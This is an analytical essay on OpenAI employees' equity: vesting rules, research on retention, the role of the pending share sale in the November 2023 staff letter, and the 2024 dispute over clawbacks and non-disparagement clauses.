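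The change matters a lot for recent hires, and it affects dismissal at least as much as resignation. Under the old rule, the employee in the example above would have lost nearly half a million dollars if dismissed in month eleven. Someone in that position has good reason to avoid annoying anyone, whether by shipping an ambitious product that might fail or by declining to sign a colleague's letter. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The same protection covers an employee who declines to sign a letter.

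OpenAI is growing fast, so many of its employees are also new. The August award went to about 1,000 people, reported as a third of the full-time staff, which implies a workforce of around 3,000. The Journal put the workforce at roughly 4,000 at the end of the year. Even if the two figures were counted differently, a substantial minority of employees had probably been there for less than a year.

Companies had used the cliff for decades to keep employees, so OpenAI gave up a retention tool by removing it. Peter Walker, who leads research at Carta, a company that manages share records for start-ups, thinks OpenAI decided that missing out on a talented recruit was worse than seeing one leave after six months with a considerable sum. He adds that OpenAI's equity is much easier to sell than most start-ups' and doubts that many start-ups will copy the change (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the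 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).

### Does unvested equity keep people from leaving?

It is hard to demonstrate that employees stay to collect equity they would otherwise lose, even though it seems obvious. Companies may grant the most unvested equity to the employees they most fear losing. If those employees then leave at an ordinary rate, unvested equity will appear to have no effect in a simple comparison, even if it kept some of them from leaving.

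An American accounting rule provided a way around this. From 2005, FAS 123-R required companies to count stock options as an expense, including unvested options granted years earlier. Companies could avoid the charge on those older options by letting them vest before the rule took effect, and 723 of them did. Their executives could then leave without forfeiting the options. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) examined the effects of this change.

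Companies that vested equity early might have differed from the rest in other ways, so the researchers used the timing of the deadline. Companies whose financial year ended between June and December had to act in 2005, while those whose year ended between January and May had until 2006. Companies had set their year-ends long before anyone thought of the rule. Departures rose at the first group and then, a year later, at the second, as would be expected if early vesting caused them.

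On average, early vesting gave chief executives their options 19 months sooner and let those who left keep an extra $0.8 million each, about a year's equity pay. The researchers estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the fraction of a company's options that vested early raised the voluntary departure rate among chief executives from 5 to 21.2 per cent a year. Among top executives more broadly, turnover rose from 8.8 to 21.3 per cent.

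The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In an earlier draft, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015) found no increase in departures among outside directors, who held little unvested equity, which makes general upheaval at these companies a less likely explanation. But the estimated rise in chief executives' turnover was only 1.7 percentage points when they simply compared companies that had released options early with those that had not, against 13 points with the deadline method. They acknowledged that the larger estimate applies to companies whose decision depended on the deadline, and might not hold elsewhere.

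Companies that lost executives later raised the pay of the ones who stayed by 11 per cent, compared with similar companies that had lost nobody, and paid new chief executives 32 per cent more. The researchers think boards learned from the departures what their executives could earn elsewhere. OpenAI's August award, which came within weeks of Meta's hiring, fits that pattern, because some people left and about a thousand who stayed got a raise.

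For ordinary employees, the effect looks smaller and mostly temporary. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) followed workplaces at companies that had made large option grants to a broad range of staff. Turnover was about two percentage points a year lower in the three years after a grant, while the options were vesting. If half the workforce held options and a fifth would normally leave each year, that would mean about one in five departures among holders was avoided. In the fourth year, when most of the options had probably vested, turnover rose and reversed 87 per cent of the reduction, so the grants had mainly delayed departures.

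The reduction appeared only where the stock market had done well since the grant. This is good evidence that the options' value caused it, because if prices have fallen, an option is worth little and an employee forfeits almost nothing by leaving. A working-paper version, *The Option To Quit*, also found a larger effect at companies that led their markets.

*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) used records of individual employees to observe directly how they wait for options to vest before quitting. Option holders' quitting rate rose by 88 to 239 per cent shortly after a vesting date, and Gong, Zhang and Zhou calculated that people had delayed leaving by three to five months. The effect was stronger when the options were more valuable and absent among employees who left involuntarily.

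### How far this applies to AI researchers

OpenAI's staff are more like the employees in the last two studies than like chief executives, but the sums they have at stake are closer to the chief executives', or well above them. An extra $0.8 million was enough to change how chief executives of listed companies behaved, and the researcher in the example has more than four times that at stake. Based on the amount of money alone, unvested equity should discourage OpenAI's staff from leaving more than it discouraged the employees Aldatmaz and colleagues studied.

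The form of the equity supports the same conclusion. Most of the evidence concerns options, whereas OpenAI's units and shares still give staff some reason to stay after a fall in price that would make an option worthless. The company can also keep making new grants before old ones finish vesting, so the surge in departures that followed the end of vesting elsewhere might never come.

The job market, however, makes it easier for an OpenAI researcher to leave than for a chief executive. Few chief executive jobs are open, and taking one may mean moving to another city and another industry. An OpenAI researcher can find several competitors within a few miles, and she can join one immediately because California bans noncompete clauses, the contract terms that stop people from joining a rival. When those competitors also replace the equity she forfeits, even a very large grant may keep her only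 until someone matches it. Chief executives negotiate such payments too, but AI researchers are in an unusual position because several wealthy companies are bidding for the same few hundred people at once.

These studies cover employees who resigned one at a time from companies that kept operating, and the shares they gave up still had value. None covers a workforce that threatened to leave together. If $6 billion of OpenAI employees' equity vests each year, with two years of vesting left on average, their unvested equity comes to about $12 billion at grant-date prices. A rival would need at least that much to replace everyone's equity in full. But if everyone left together, it could probably offer much less, because unvested shares in a company that had lost its staff would be worth little.

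## November 2023: the staff letter and the share sale that hung on it

A walkout that made unvested equity nearly worthless would do the same to vested equity, which is usually much larger for long-serving staff. They can therefore lose far more from a collapse in the share price than from resigning. OpenAI's employees faced that risk for four days in November 2023.

### Who loses most when the price falls

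Suppose an engineer has $20 million in vested equity and $4 million unvested. If she resigns, she forfeits the $4 million. If she stays and a board decision halves the share price, she loses $12 million. Resigning in protest would not recover that loss, and she would also forfeit her unvested equity, by then worth $2 million.

Colleagues with the same $4 million unvested can have very different exposure.

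| Employee | Vested | Unvested | Forfeits by leaving | Loses if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent hire | $0 | $4 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Halfway through a grant | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Long-serving engineer | $20 million | $4 million | $4 million | $12 million |

If the share price halves, employees with more vested than unvested equity lose more from the fall than they would have lost by leaving. In a near-total collapse, almost all employees would. After a 90 per cent fall, this is true of anyone whose vested equity is more than one-ninth of their unvested equity, and someone a year into a four-year grant already has one-third as much vested as unvested.

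The engineer's exposure to the share price gives her a reason to join a threat that might reverse the decision, but not to resign alone, because her departure would not restore the price. If she thinks her signature on a letter raises the chance of a reversal by a tenth of a percentage point, signing is worth $12,000 to her. Signing takes a minute, so it is worthwhile provided she doesn't expect to have to resign, or expects another employer to make up what she would lose.

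### The dismissal and the $86 billion sale

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's staff were within weeks of being able to sell some of their equity. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, had invested nearly $130 million earlier in 2023 at a valuation of $29 billion. In October it led a tender offer for employees' units that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Fortune (2023). The Information reported that the buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, and possibly more.

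If OpenAI's valuation had fallen from $86 billion back to the earlier $29 billion and unit prices had fallen in proportion, the engineer's $24 million in equity would have shrunk to about $8 million. She would also have lost the chance to sell part of it, perhaps for years.

The directors announced the dismissal at noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours, and several senior researchers followed. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, made his first call that day to Kushner. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell their units told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. That night The Information reported that the sale appeared safe after all, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back.

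The weekend's talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. On Monday, *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reported that the buyers had not yet wired the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Altman returned late on Tuesday, and the sale was then back on track. A person familiar with it expected it to close the following month.

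### What Microsoft offered

Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI and depended on its models, so it had its own reasons to keep the staff together. GeekWire reconstructed Microsoft's response from more than 200 documents that Musk's side had selected in his lawsuit. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. On Sunday night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Nadella said in a deposition that the worst outcome would have been for them all to join Microsoft's competitors.

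Microsoft's promise on pay was much vaguer than its promise of jobs. It had agreed verbally to match OpenAI employees' pay, but some of them doubted that it would, according to Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider report. Microsoft had recently laid off workers and frozen salaries, and its own employees were angry about the offer.

Nadella confirmed that Microsoft had privately estimated the cost of taking in the OpenAI team at roughly $25 billion. GeekWire describes this as enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity, while The American Bazaar, reporting on his trial testimony, says it covered salaries, stock packages and "equity expectations". The second description seems closer. The estimate comes to $32 million for each of about 770 people and was 29 per cent of the $86 billion valuation, which looks more like the value of everything staff held than of the unvested part alone.

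The difference would have mattered a great deal to the engineer with $20 million vested. If Microsoft replaced only her unvested equity, she would recover the $4 million she forfeited but still own $20 million of units in a company without staff. If it replaced all $24 million, she might have to earn it again. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, guessed at the time that Microsoft would swap the units for its own stock, vesting over several years. She could then have lost equity she had already earned if she left before the new stock vested.

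Staff had other offers. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, promised to match the full cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Such offers made the threat to leave believable, even if few people wanted to accept them.

Few employees apparently wanted to join Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which draws on the same Business Insider report, quotes a former employee who called the plan to move there "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". A current employee called Microsoft the biggest and slowest of the large technology companies. Insiders also said staff were ready to carry out the threat, though many would have been looking for jobs at other AI start-ups. These accounts are compatible, because someone could want Altman's return most and still prefer Microsoft to an emptied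 OpenAI. The directors could see that nearly everyone had somewhere to go, but they could not tell how reluctant employees were to go there.

### The letter

On Monday 20 November, the staff sent the board a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (Fox Business, *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*). The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive the previous Friday, and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman.

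More than 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed the letter when Fox Business obtained it. Employees posted running totals on Twitter. Lilian Weng reported about 650 signatures, and Will Depue later reported 730, or 95 per cent of the company (The Decoder, 2023).

Accounts of who wrote the letter differ. Shontell understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft it, while Business Insider attributed it to a group of longtime employees with the most influence and the most equity. Both could be right, and in either case the drafting began with people who had a lot to lose if the share price collapsed. Investors had no unvested equity to forfeit, but they would also lose money in a collapse. *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023) reports that some were considering suing the directors because they feared that OpenAI might become worthless.

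### Did the sale depend on Altman?

The argument that money drove the letter has three premises: staff knew that the sale depended on Altman, most signers stood to gain from the sale, and they would not have signed without that prospect.

There is good evidence that employees knew the sale was at risk. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* repeated The Information's story on Saturday, two days before the letter, so anyone planning to sell would probably have seen it. An employee later told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. This is one anonymous person's view, though it is unusually frank.

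But the sale depended on the staff as well as on Altman. Investors buying at an $86 billion valuation would be paying mostly for the researchers and their future work. Once nearly all the staff had threatened to leave unless Altman came back, no sensible buyer would pay that price until he did. The sale therefore depended on his return partly because of the signers' own threat, and that dependence made signing worthwhile. If the same 700 people had announced that they would work for Shear, Thrive might have returned with a lower offer, one of the outcomes the former employees had expected on Saturday.

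By Monday afternoon, an individual employee could not undo her colleagues' threat, so her equity was probably safer if the board gave in quickly, whatever she thought of Altman.

### How many signers stood to gain?

Asplund estimated in *OpenAI governance by force* that an engineer with two years at OpenAI could sell roughly $8 million of units at the $86 billion valuation, and that many senior staff could sell significantly more. The estimate may be high for an ordinary engineer. Asplund put technical pay at a minimum of $925,000 a year, about a third of it in cash, which leaves about $620,000 a year in equity. Two years of that equity, multiplied by the 4.3-fold rise in value since investors bought in during 2021, comes to about $5.3 million.

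The sale was also too small to pay everyone such sums. A billion dollars would buy $8 million of units from only 125 people. Split equally among 770 employees, it would come to $1.3 million each, and other holders wanted to sell too. If the reported two-year holding rule applied, many of OpenAI's most recent hires could not have sold anything. The number of eligible signers is not public. The cash due in December may have mattered a great deal to a minority of them and very little to the rest.

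Many more employees stood to lose money than had the right to sell. Someone who had joined that summer had no vested units, but had been promised units that would become worthless if the company collapsed. Almost everyone therefore had some financial reason to want the crisis over. The amounts at stake probably ranged from a few hundred thousand dollars to hundreds of millions.

This range allows a rough test of whether money was the main motive. If it was, employees with little equity should have signed less often than those with a lot. In the end, only about 40 people had not signed. Suppose a fifth of the company, 154 people, had too little equity to care about. Even if all 40 were in that group, 114 of its members signed, or 74 per cent. Many people therefore signed for reasons other than their own equity, unless almost nobody at OpenAI had a small stake.

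Employees who did not sign for money could still have been following colleagues who did. If senior staff with large holdings drafted the letter and asked their teams to join, equity could have caused the letter even if most signers had other motives.

### Would staff have signed without equity?

Employees may instead have signed out of loyalty to Altman. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, had already resigned on Friday night, two days before Microsoft announced that it would hire anyone. He gave up whatever unvested equity he had, with no public promise that anyone would replace it. A researcher of his standing could expect good offers, but it is hard to see how resigning that quickly would protect a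 share sale.

The later signers' loyalty is hard to separate from their financial interest. Asplund points out that the growth of employees' equity was directly linked to Altman's fundraising success. The company's valuation had nearly tripled in 2023. An employee may have trusted Altman both to lead OpenAI well and to make her rich, without distinguishing between the two.

The directors also failed to explain Altman's dismissal to staff. In public they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and the signers complained that they had still received no clear explanation. Nadella could not get one either. He told the jury in 2026 that the handling of the dismissal was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. During the talks, it was an executive, Anna Makanju, who wrote to reassure employees that "we have a plan", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands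 firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023).

Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, publicly explained the decision to remove Altman only after he had returned. Fortune (2023) reported that she wrote that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. At the Musk trial, she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the directors had doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them. Toner also testified that Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had influenced the decision.

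If employees had heard all this on the Friday, some might have weighed it against the money. Without it, even a person with no equity could reasonably have objected to directors who removed a successful chief executive and would not say why. The board's silence is therefore enough to explain some signatures. It may also have increased the influence of equity on other employees, who could see what they might lose but not what good would come of accepting the loss.

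Fear that OpenAI would collapse appears most often in sworn testimony. Sutskever had written the board a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He told the court he later signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She believed Altman's return was "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate", according to a Business Insider article reposted by SarkariForms.

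Sutskever's case is especially hard to explain by money alone. His stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Scaled to the 2023 valuation, that is very roughly $700 million. He still voted to dismiss Altman when the share sale was weeks from closing. Perhaps he did not foresee how far the price might fall. He changed sides once staff began to leave, which could equally reflect concern for the organisation or for his equity.

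Testimony given two and a half years later can't settle whether employees signed for money. Neither witness had any reason to tell a jury that they had, and Campbell appeared for Musk, whose lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had strayed from its mission. Still, her reason is believable because it doesn't flatter Altman or the company. She had doubts about Altman's priorities but signed to bring him back because she thought the alternative was worse.

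Pressure from colleagues and managers would have led undecided employees to sign. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to do so. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". In a 2024 interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said that employees had heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's immediate return or OpenAI's destruction. She added that they had seen Altman retaliate against critics and feared what might happen to them, a claim that *We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter* also reports.

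Toner had an interest in attributing the revolt to something other than employees' disapproval of her board. But the risk she describes grew as more people signed, whether or not Altman would have punished anyone. The number of employees who had not signed fell from about 270 when the letter had 500 signatures to 40 when it had 730, and Altman, who was likely to return as chief executive, could easily find out who those 40 were. Employees with no equity would have felt this pressure, but those with large unvested grants would have felt it more, because losing their jobs would also have meant forfeiting the grants.

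Each of these explanations probably accounts for some signatures, and most signers may have had several reasons at once. Staff who wanted to protect their equity had good reason to demand Altman's return, but it is unclear how many would have signed if they had held none. Estimating that would require comparing employees who had similar views of Altman and the board but very different holdings, and OpenAI has published neither the holdings nor the names of those who declined to sign. A dispute in which the board's decision raised the share price would also be informative, because loyalty to management and financial interest would then favour opposite sides.

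### If the sale had closed first

The directors could have removed the most immediate financial grievance by waiting until the buyers had paid. Suppose the engineer had by then sold $5 million of her $20 million in vested equity. If the dismissal had then halved the share price, she would have lost $9.5 million instead of $12 million, because the cash would have been safe. That is still more than twice the $4 million she would forfeit by leaving.

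A colleague with $2 million vested and $1 million unvested might have sold all her vested equity. The same fall would then have cost her $500,000 instead of $1.5 million. A limited sale therefore protects employees with modest holdings much better than those with the most equity. The longtime staff whom Business Insider credited with drafting the letter would still have had most of their wealth in OpenAI.

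## Vested equity that could be taken back: the 2024 dispute

An employer ordinarily cannot take back vested equity when an employee resigns, because the employee has already earned it. OpenAI's staff could not rely on this before the summer of 2024. The company's documents allowed a *clawback*, the cancellation or forced repurchase of vested equity, and OpenAI used the threat of one to make departing employees promise never to criticise the company.

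Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox, made the terms public in two reports in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had just resigned as leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike's announcement said only "I resigned", and former colleagues who might have explained the departures kept quiet.

### What departing employees had to sign

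Piper (2024) reported on 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, that OpenAI's exit agreement was keeping former employees silent. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

Piper's second report, which Vox published on 22 May along with the documents, described the procedure. In a separation letter, OpenAI told employees with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep those units. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over past events. OpenAI's version also included the confidentiality terms and the ban on criticism, which employees had little reason to expect if they knew only that they would have to sign "a release".

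In practice, people had much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven, which left little time to find a lawyer who understood profit participation units. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within the seven days. The company told another employee, who had asked for two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity" and that it was "just doing things by the book".

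Most people signed. One who refused and took legal advice received a second set of papers, which dropped the warning that OpenAI might cancel his units and instead said he could not take part in future share sales unless he signed.

A contract usually needs each side to give the other something, which lawyers call consideration. In return for lifelong silence, OpenAI offered employees only equity they had already earned. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a superalignment researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, received a more ordinary offer. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*, the company dismissed him just before his vesting cliff, with equity worth close to $1 million about to vest, and offered him that equity if he signed the exit papers. He refused. Aschenbrenner would have gained equity he did not yet own by agreeing to stay silent, whereas colleagues with vested units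 would have had to give up equity they already owned to remain free to speak.

### Cancellation, forced repurchase and exclusion from sales

Documents other than the exit agreement gave OpenAI significant further powers over vested units. Vox found several in the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) found another in a document for Aestas, a company OpenAI had set up to manage share sales. The table shows how these powers would affect the engineer who left with 3,000 vested units, priced at $300 each.

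| Power | What the documents allowed | What happens to her $900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Units lapse if a leaver does not sign within 60 days. OpenAI may also reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero | She loses all of it |
| Forced repurchase | OpenAI may buy out a former employee at "fair market value" whenever it likes | She receives cash but no later growth |
| Exclusion from sales | OpenAI decides who may take part in a sale | She keeps the units and cannot sell them |

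Cancelling vested equity would have cost a departing employee the most and was the hardest to defend in law. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Beth Barnes signed the agreement when she left OpenAI and went on to run METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She wrote that lawyers had since advised her the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

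OpenAI could also cancel the vested equity of current employees. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the agreements staff signed when they joined put their vested equity at risk if the company dismissed them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. An employee who disclosed a safety problem could therefore have lost her job and all her equity, vested and unvested. Hilton credited OpenAI with recently withdrawing that clause.

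The Aestas document let OpenAI force a repurchase "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion", so an employee could lose out even if the price was fair. If the company had bought the engineer out at $300 a unit shortly before a funding round at $600, she would have missed $900,000 of growth.

Former employees also feared that OpenAI could take their units for nothing, and some asked the company whether it could. Each time they received a grant, they had sent the US tax authority a form giving its fair market value as $0. The forms probably didn't allow this, because they reported the value on the day of the grant and don't fix it years later. Holders of profits interests often report zero because the interest would pay nothing if the company closed that day. OpenAI would also have struggled to defend a price of $0 after investors had paid for the same units at an $86 billion valuation.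 The company told CNBC that it had never cancelled vested equity or required a repurchase at $0.

Excluding former employees from sales was the easiest threat to carry out. OpenAI controlled every sale, so it could make a former employee's units nearly worthless to her without taking any of them. Vox pointed out that the company could still truthfully say it had never clawed back anyone's equity. The exit papers also allowed former employees to take part in a sale only if they complied with all applicable company policies "as determined by OpenAI".

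In at least two earlier share sales, OpenAI let former employees sell up to $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, regardless of what they had signed when they left. Former employees, however, were asking who would count as eligible. One had written to OpenAI in late May to ask under what circumstances it would exclude someone, and had received no reply by the time CNBC published its report.

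Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but that private companies generally give themselves a lot of discretion over share repurchases. OpenAI was unusual in using that discretion to enforce a ban on criticism.

### What the executives knew

In its first response after Piper's report appeared, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI's spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

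Altman went further the next day, writing on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that the exit papers should never have contained a provision for cancelling it. He said he had not known about this and should have, and called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the message. He took responsibility for how long it had lasted.

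The leaked papers make these accounts harder to accept. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then head of the people department, had signed the separation letter containing the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the exit agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, which were dated 10 April 2023 and contained broad powers over vested units. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got there without Altman's knowledge.

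Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had known all along, although Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he had. Chief executives sign long legal documents that they haven't read closely. Altman could also have known that the holding company's papers allowed units to be cancelled without knowing that the personnel department habitually threatened to do it. Kwon is harder to excuse, because his name was on a letter that stated the condition in one plain sentence.

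The most charitable explanation is that lawyers wrote harsh terms in 2019 and the people who processed resignations applied them routinely. The remark about doing things "by the book" fits this explanation, but the second set of papers does not. When the former employee challenged the threat to cancel his units, somebody at OpenAI chose to replace it with a threat to stop him selling them. Vox could not establish who had authorised the change.

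### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence, and he refused to sign the exit papers.

He told The New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald carried, that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million. Earlier, in a discussion started by the user simeon_c on the online forum LessWrong, he had guessed that the equity he was giving up was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Together, the two figures imply that the rest of the family's net worth was at most about $300,000.

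Kokotajlo wrote on the forum that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI later, but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say or whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He still wasn't completely free to speak, because he remained bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he said he had told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical. The company accepted his decision. Kwon said his team noticed the problem at about that time, so Kokotajlo's refusal may have drawn their attention to it.

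Kokotajlo kept his equity. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who represented him without charge, described OpenAI as having restored it, while OpenAI maintained that it had never cancelled anyone's units. Both descriptions fit the dates. Kokotajlo had resigned himself to losing the money, but the 60-day deadline had probably not arrived when OpenAI gave up the power to cancel units on 23 May, since sixty days from any date in April ends on 31 May at the earliest.

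### The price of criticism after leaving

The long-serving engineer with $20 million vested and $4 million unvested would have forfeited the $4 million by resigning, whether or not she signed the exit agreement, as she would have at any other company. If she refused to sign so that she could speak freely, she also risked losing the $20 million.

That price did not depend on how hard she was to replace or on what a competitor would pay her. A rival might replace her unvested equity to get her work, but it has no reason to pay her $20 million for the freedom to criticise OpenAI. On LessWrong, simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work could repay part of Kokotajlo's loss, to reward him and encourage others. Other participants in the discussion thought the money might do more good in a legal challenge to the agreement. A departing employee could not count on either form of help.

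The employees who had been there longest also had the most equity to lose by speaking, and they usually knew the most about how the company had made its decisions. A recent hire with nothing vested could refuse to sign without losing any equity, but would usually have less to tell.

This weakened staff as a check on management. Part of a resignation's influence comes from the reasons the person gives. When a respected safety researcher leaves and explains that management ignored a danger, the directors learn something that executives may not have told them, and colleagues can judge whether to follow. Without that explanation, both groups have to guess why she left. Colleagues are also less likely to act together when they don't know how many earlier departures were protests.

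Because the agreement required former employees to keep its existence secret, journalists and regulators could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing had no complaints or was keeping quiet to avoid losing vested equity.

On paper, the directors could also have used the clawback powers in November 2023. Altman had signed the incorporation documents seven months before the board dismissed him, and the powers belonged to the company, which the nonprofit board controlled. The directors could have warned 700 people threatening to leave for Microsoft that they might never sell their vested units. No account suggests that the directors considered this, and the warning would have meant little once a walkout had made the units nearly worthless. The powers would have been more useful in a smaller dispute, and management would normally have exercised them, since executives run departures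 and share sales.

### Does an unused threat do harm?

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never taken anyone's vested equity. Nobody has produced a case that contradicts this. But one would also expect no cancellations if the threat worked, because OpenAI had no reason to cancel the units of people who signed. Only refusals could show whether OpenAI would have carried out the threat, and very few people refused. Kokotajlo thought cancellation likely enough that he and his wife treated the $1.7 million as the cost of his decision not to sign.

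Barnes's testimony is the best evidence on OpenAI's side. She wrote that, as far as she could recall, the possibility of losing her equity had never affected what she said about the company. It had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take the units back or stop her selling them, and she had assumed that the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. But she had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, so by the time of the dispute she had no units to lose, unlike people who still held most of their wealth in them.

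She thought other pressures, none of which depends on a clawback, did more to discourage safety-related criticism of AI companies. Confidentiality agreements covered whatever an employee had seen inside the company. A company could make life harder for a critic's friends who still worked there, or become less willing to collaborate on research. Many researchers also preferred to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

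Events after OpenAI withdrew the threat support both sides. On 4 June, less than two weeks after the release letters went out, five named former employees signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about risks from AI. Among other things, it asked companies not to retaliate against critics "by hindering any vested economic benefit". Four current OpenAI employees also signed, all anonymously. The timing suggests that the exit agreement had kept some people from speaking out, although Leike's resignation and Piper's reports had also given them new reasons to speak. The anonymous signatures show that some current employees still feared retaliation after OpenAI withdrew the threat to vested equity, and they still had jobs and unvested grants to lose.

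The threat also damaged trust in OpenAI's leadership. An employee who resigned in June wrote in a company-wide chat channel that the leadership's responses had completely broken his trust in them. He asked Altman how anyone could trust him to distribute the benefits of AI when OpenAI had threatened its own departing staff. OpenAI paid people largely in equity they could not yet sell, so doubts about whether it would honour that equity made its pay offers less valuable. A candidate who sees a 10 per cent chance of losing a $2 million grant should value it at $1.8 million, or less if she is averse to risk.

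### What OpenAI withdrew

On 22 May, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had removed the wording from its standard exit contract and was releasing most former employees from their promises not to criticise the company.

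In a memo seen by CNBC (2024), OpenAI told former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the bans on criticising the company or soliciting its staff. The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. Piper believed that these included Sutskever's and probably those of the former OpenAI executives who founded Anthropic, a rival AI company.

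The letters left room for doubt. William Saunders, one of the former employees who signed the June letter, quoted OpenAI's letter to him as saying that the company "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", an intention that could change. Barnes noted that under the original terms, only a document signed by both parties could alter the agreement, so the legal effect of an email was uncertain. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received a letter freeing him to criticise the company, but he thought he still could not disclose that he had ever been forbidden to do so. He wrote to the personnel department for permission to mention it, which the department gave.

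OpenAI does seem to have released most people, though. Piper had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the letters went out, and all of them later told her they had been released. She knew of no one who had signed after 2019 and didn't get a letter, except people with mutual agreements.

The May letters dealt with cancellation but not with forced repurchases or exclusion from sales. OpenAI addressed those only a month later, after more press coverage. In June, CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported a new document in which OpenAI promised not to enforce any provision forcing holders to give up equity at fair market value, and promised to revise its paperwork to match. Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and people who had joined competitors could take part in sales. Current employees would still have priority if holders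 wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

This came close to the commitment Piper had called for in May, that OpenAI would never stop anyone from selling because they had refused to sign something or had criticised the company. Equal limits are a somewhat weaker promise, because they apply only to people the company admits to the sale. The sale at the end of 2024 used the looser rules, and Goldman noted that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might be able to sell any OpenAI equity he still held.

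### The complaint to the securities regulator

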